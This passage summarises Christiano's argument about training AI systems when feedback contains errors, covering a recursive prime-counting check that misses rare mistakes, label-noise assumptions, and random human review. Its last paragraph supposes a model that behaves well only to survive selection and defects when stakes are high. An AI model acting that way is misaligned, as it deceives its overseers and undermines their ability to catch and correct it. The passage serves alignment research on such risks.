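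He illustrates the danger with a system that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check an answer, the trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left, which is easy to check by hand. If the system's only error is to count 1 as prime, its final answer is wrong every time. Only one run in 8,000 reaches the number 1, so the checks almost never catch the error.

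This failure can occur without an adversary. Christiano argues that if a design breaks under adversarial errors, its training data probably leaves out something important. He says its developers should either find an assumption that rules out the particular failure or distrust the design. The Massart condition, under which most labels at every input are correct, is one such assumption for label noise. Evidence that human errors are milder than adversarial ones supports such assumptions for some data, but not where raters share a misconception.

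He also describes two cases, which he calls outlandish, in which the errors would be adversarial. Training might select a model that behaves well only because this lets it survive selection, and that stops behaving well when the stakes are high. Or a system might come to believe that it lives in a simulation that is about to end. A design that tolerates a few errors at the worst moments would withstand both, as long as the learner keeps receiving feedback. If people review a random 1% of its decisions, each corrected mistake represents about 100 bad decisions, so a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. A model that developers release and never update has no such guarantee.
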